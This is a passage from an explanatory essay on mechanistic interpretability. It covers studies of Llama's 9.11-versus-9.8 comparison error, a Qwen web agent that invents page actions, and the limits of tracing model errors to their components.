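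The same error has at least two other explanations. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes it to how models split numbers into tokens. "9.11" often becomes "9", "." and "11", while "9.9" becomes "9", "." and "9", so the model compares 11 with 9. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) attributes it to the format of the prompt. When asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger, Llama 3.1 8B was always wrong if the prompt used "Q:" and "A:", and always right if it used a plainer format that ended with "Answer:".

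Sandoval also tried four other pairs of numbers, and the results are a useful check on all three explanations.

| Pair | Digits after the point | Answer in the "Q:" and "A:" format | After Sandoval's repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | 8 and 11 | Wrong | Right |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | 9 and 11 | Wrong | Still wrong |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | 7 and 12 | Right | – |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | 4 and 25 | Right | – |
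| 7.85 and 7.9 | 85 and 9 | Right | – |

A model that compared the digits after the point as whole numbers would get all five pairs wrong, but Llama got three right. Reading the numbers as dates doesn't explain the results either, because 8.12 also comes after 8.7 in the calendar. The attacks of 11 September could make 9.11 a special case, but not 10.11. The format alone can't explain the errors, because all five pairs had the same format and Llama got only two wrong. So none of the three explanations passes the third test, predicting new cases.

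Sandoval corrected the answer by copying the output of the attention heads in layer 10 from a run in the plain format into a run in the failing one. Doing the same at layers 9 or 11 did not correct it, and copying in the other direction at layer 10 produced the error. This is good evidence that something in layer 10 matters for this pair. However, Sandoval reports that the intervention worked for 80% of the pairs, although only two pairs showed the error and it fixed one of them. The thousand trials behind the main result add little evidence, because they repeated one question with the randomness turned off.

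The most surprising claim is that any eight of the 16 even-numbered heads were enough for the repair, while no set of odd-numbered heads worked. The numbers are only labels, and changing them would not affect the model's answers, so there is no obvious reason why training would make even-numbered heads different from odd-numbered ones. Researchers should replicate the result before relying on it.

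The three explanations could all be partly right. Splitting the number would make "11" available as a whole number, the neurons for dates would make that reading more likely, and the format would affect how much that reading influences the answer. Researchers could test this by suppressing the neurons for dates in both formats and on all five pairs.

### A web agent that invented buttons

Many models now act as agents, which choose one action after another to complete a task. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (November 2026), Aghzal, Geva and colleagues applied the standard tools to an agent that hallucinated. The agent, Qwen2.5-7B, carried out tasks on live websites and was given a list of the possible actions on each page. In one task, to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the used-car site CarMax, it tried to type into a search box that was not on the list,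 when it should have clicked "Shop". Of the 2,071 actions the researchers recorded, 32.6% were not on the list. The model most often invented elements with names like "Search", "Explore" or "Find", which suited its plan but did not match the page.

The researchers could predict these errors fairly well. They trained a probe on the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and it gave an invented action a higher score than a valid one 80% of the time. They could also prevent most of them. Steering the model along a probe's direction at a slightly later point corrected up to 85% of the invented actions and turned 7% of the valid ones into invented ones. If those rates held for all the actions, the share of invented ones would fall from about 33% to about 10%. (The measure checks only that an action exists, not that it is a sensible choice.)

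Finding the components responsible was much harder. When the researchers amplified one MLP layer tenfold, the model produced strings of nonsense, not the plausible search boxes it had invented on its own. They then adjusted components in groups, and the best combination strengthened all the attention heads in layer 22 and halved the output of three MLP layers. It corrected 8.9% of the invented actions and spoiled 2.4% of the valid ones, which would reduce the overall share of invented actions only from about 33% to 31%. Strengthening the heads in layer 27 as well corrected fewer errors and spoiled 27.6% of the valid actions, so the agent would have done worse than with no intervention.

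They had no more success in tracing the errors to a part of the prompt. Noise in the list of actions affected the model's choice far more than noise in the task description, but this doesn't show what about a particular list leads the model to invent an action. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same element and could recover it from its record of past actions, even when the list was unreadable. When the action the model had chosen was removed from the list, the model invented one in only 38% of cases.

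The repair also depended on how the actions were formatted. When the researchers presented the same actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON, a format for structured data, the probe became much less accurate and steering lost much of its effect. The direction they had found therefore partly reflected the format. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that their tools can be used to detect and change the agent's decision, but not to explain how the agent makes it.

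Researchers studying the 9.11 error identified a likely cause but couldn't predict new errors. Those studying the agent predicted errors without identifying the mechanism behind them, which is a problem for the third premise of the complaint.

### Predictions from training

Knowing how a model was trained also makes it possible to predict errors without examining its internals. The reversal curse is the best example. Anyone who knows that a model read an isolated fact in only one order can predict which question it will fail and what added text would fix it. Few explanations in this field predict new cases as well, so this one should count even though it doesn't identify any attention heads.

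Developers can predict what kinds of questions a model is likely to get wrong, but not which wrong name it will give or whether it will decline to answer. These predictions also require knowing what the training text contained, which is hard to check because a fact may appear in many wordings across billions of documents. A developer can therefore estimate how often a model will be wrong about obscure birthdays, and can flag many doubtful answers as they arise, but can't list the errors beforehand.

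### From small models to deployed ones

Standard tools can find the cause of some errors. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) examined why open models miscount repeated tokens and located the computation responsible. The paper describes a routing failure, which suggests that the right count was present inside the model but did not reach the output. The claim that current tools cannot recover the computation behind an error is therefore false in general, though it is better supported for large models and for errors in ordinary use.

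The studies that trace errors or abstentions to components have mostly used open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Their results would apply to larger models if different models develop the same circuits, a hypothesis called universality. Signals for familiar names and the order of steps in factual recall are similar in several model families, which gives the hypothesis some support. The details are less consistent across models. For example, steering had different effects on Claude and Gemma 2. A developer could use a circuit from a small model as a guide to where to look in a large one, but would have to test it again there.

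Most of this work also concerns activations. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish asking what a model is thinking from asking why it is thinking that. In the 9.11 case, the researchers found neurons that were active when they shouldn't have been. They did not establish which parameters connect a question about size to neurons for Bible verses, or what in the training text produced the connection. Editing parameters directly doesn't explain such connections either, because ROME can change a fact by editing a layer where the fact doesn't seem to be stored.

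Interpretability researchers have described many of these limits themselves. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), written by more than twenty of them, including staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, catalogues unsolved problems that restrict where the methods can be used. Naseem lists the weaknesses of each method. Activation patching needs a separate run for every combination of components, and the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Automated searches for circuits are faster but may miss a circuit that is spread across the network. It is unclear how well the results of steering generalise.

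The last two of these problems also arose in studying the web agent, along with another that comes from acting in steps. Patching requires two runs that differ in one respect, like the prompts about Japan and France. After an agent's first action, the runs differ in both page and history, so they are no longer comparable. Sparse autoencoders did not help either, because the one the researchers used had learned its features from ordinary text. The features that best separated invented actions from valid ones mostly promoted unrelated words.

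Since Amodei wrote his essay, Neuronpedia, an open platform for exploring the insides of models, has added a tool for tracing circuits and another that translates activations into text. In November 2026 it announced data on 8.6 million neurons in nine models. This makes it much quicker to look up what a neuron responds to, which was the slow part of diagnoses like Transluce's. It helps less with errors that depend on many components at once, because labels for individual neurons don't describe how they work together.

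### Repair without explanation

According to Axios, AI companies argue that people don't need to fully understand a technology to control or trust it. Work on these two errors partly supports that argument. Training on reversed text helped models answer reverse questions before anyone had examined how they store facts in the second direction, and developers taught models to abstain more often without having mapped the circuit that controls whether a model answers or abstains. Amodei mentions economies and human brain development as things that people understand in principle but not in detail.

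Developers can rely on a repair of this kind only as far as they have tested it. OpenAI trained o3 to reason better, and found through the PersonQA test that it also hallucinated more about people. Without that test, users might have been the first to notice. The web agent's developers would have had the same trouble with steering, which worked well until someone changed the format of a list. Unless they understood the mechanism well enough to tell which changes were safe, they would have to rerun the tests after every change, even one that seemed unrelated to hallucination.
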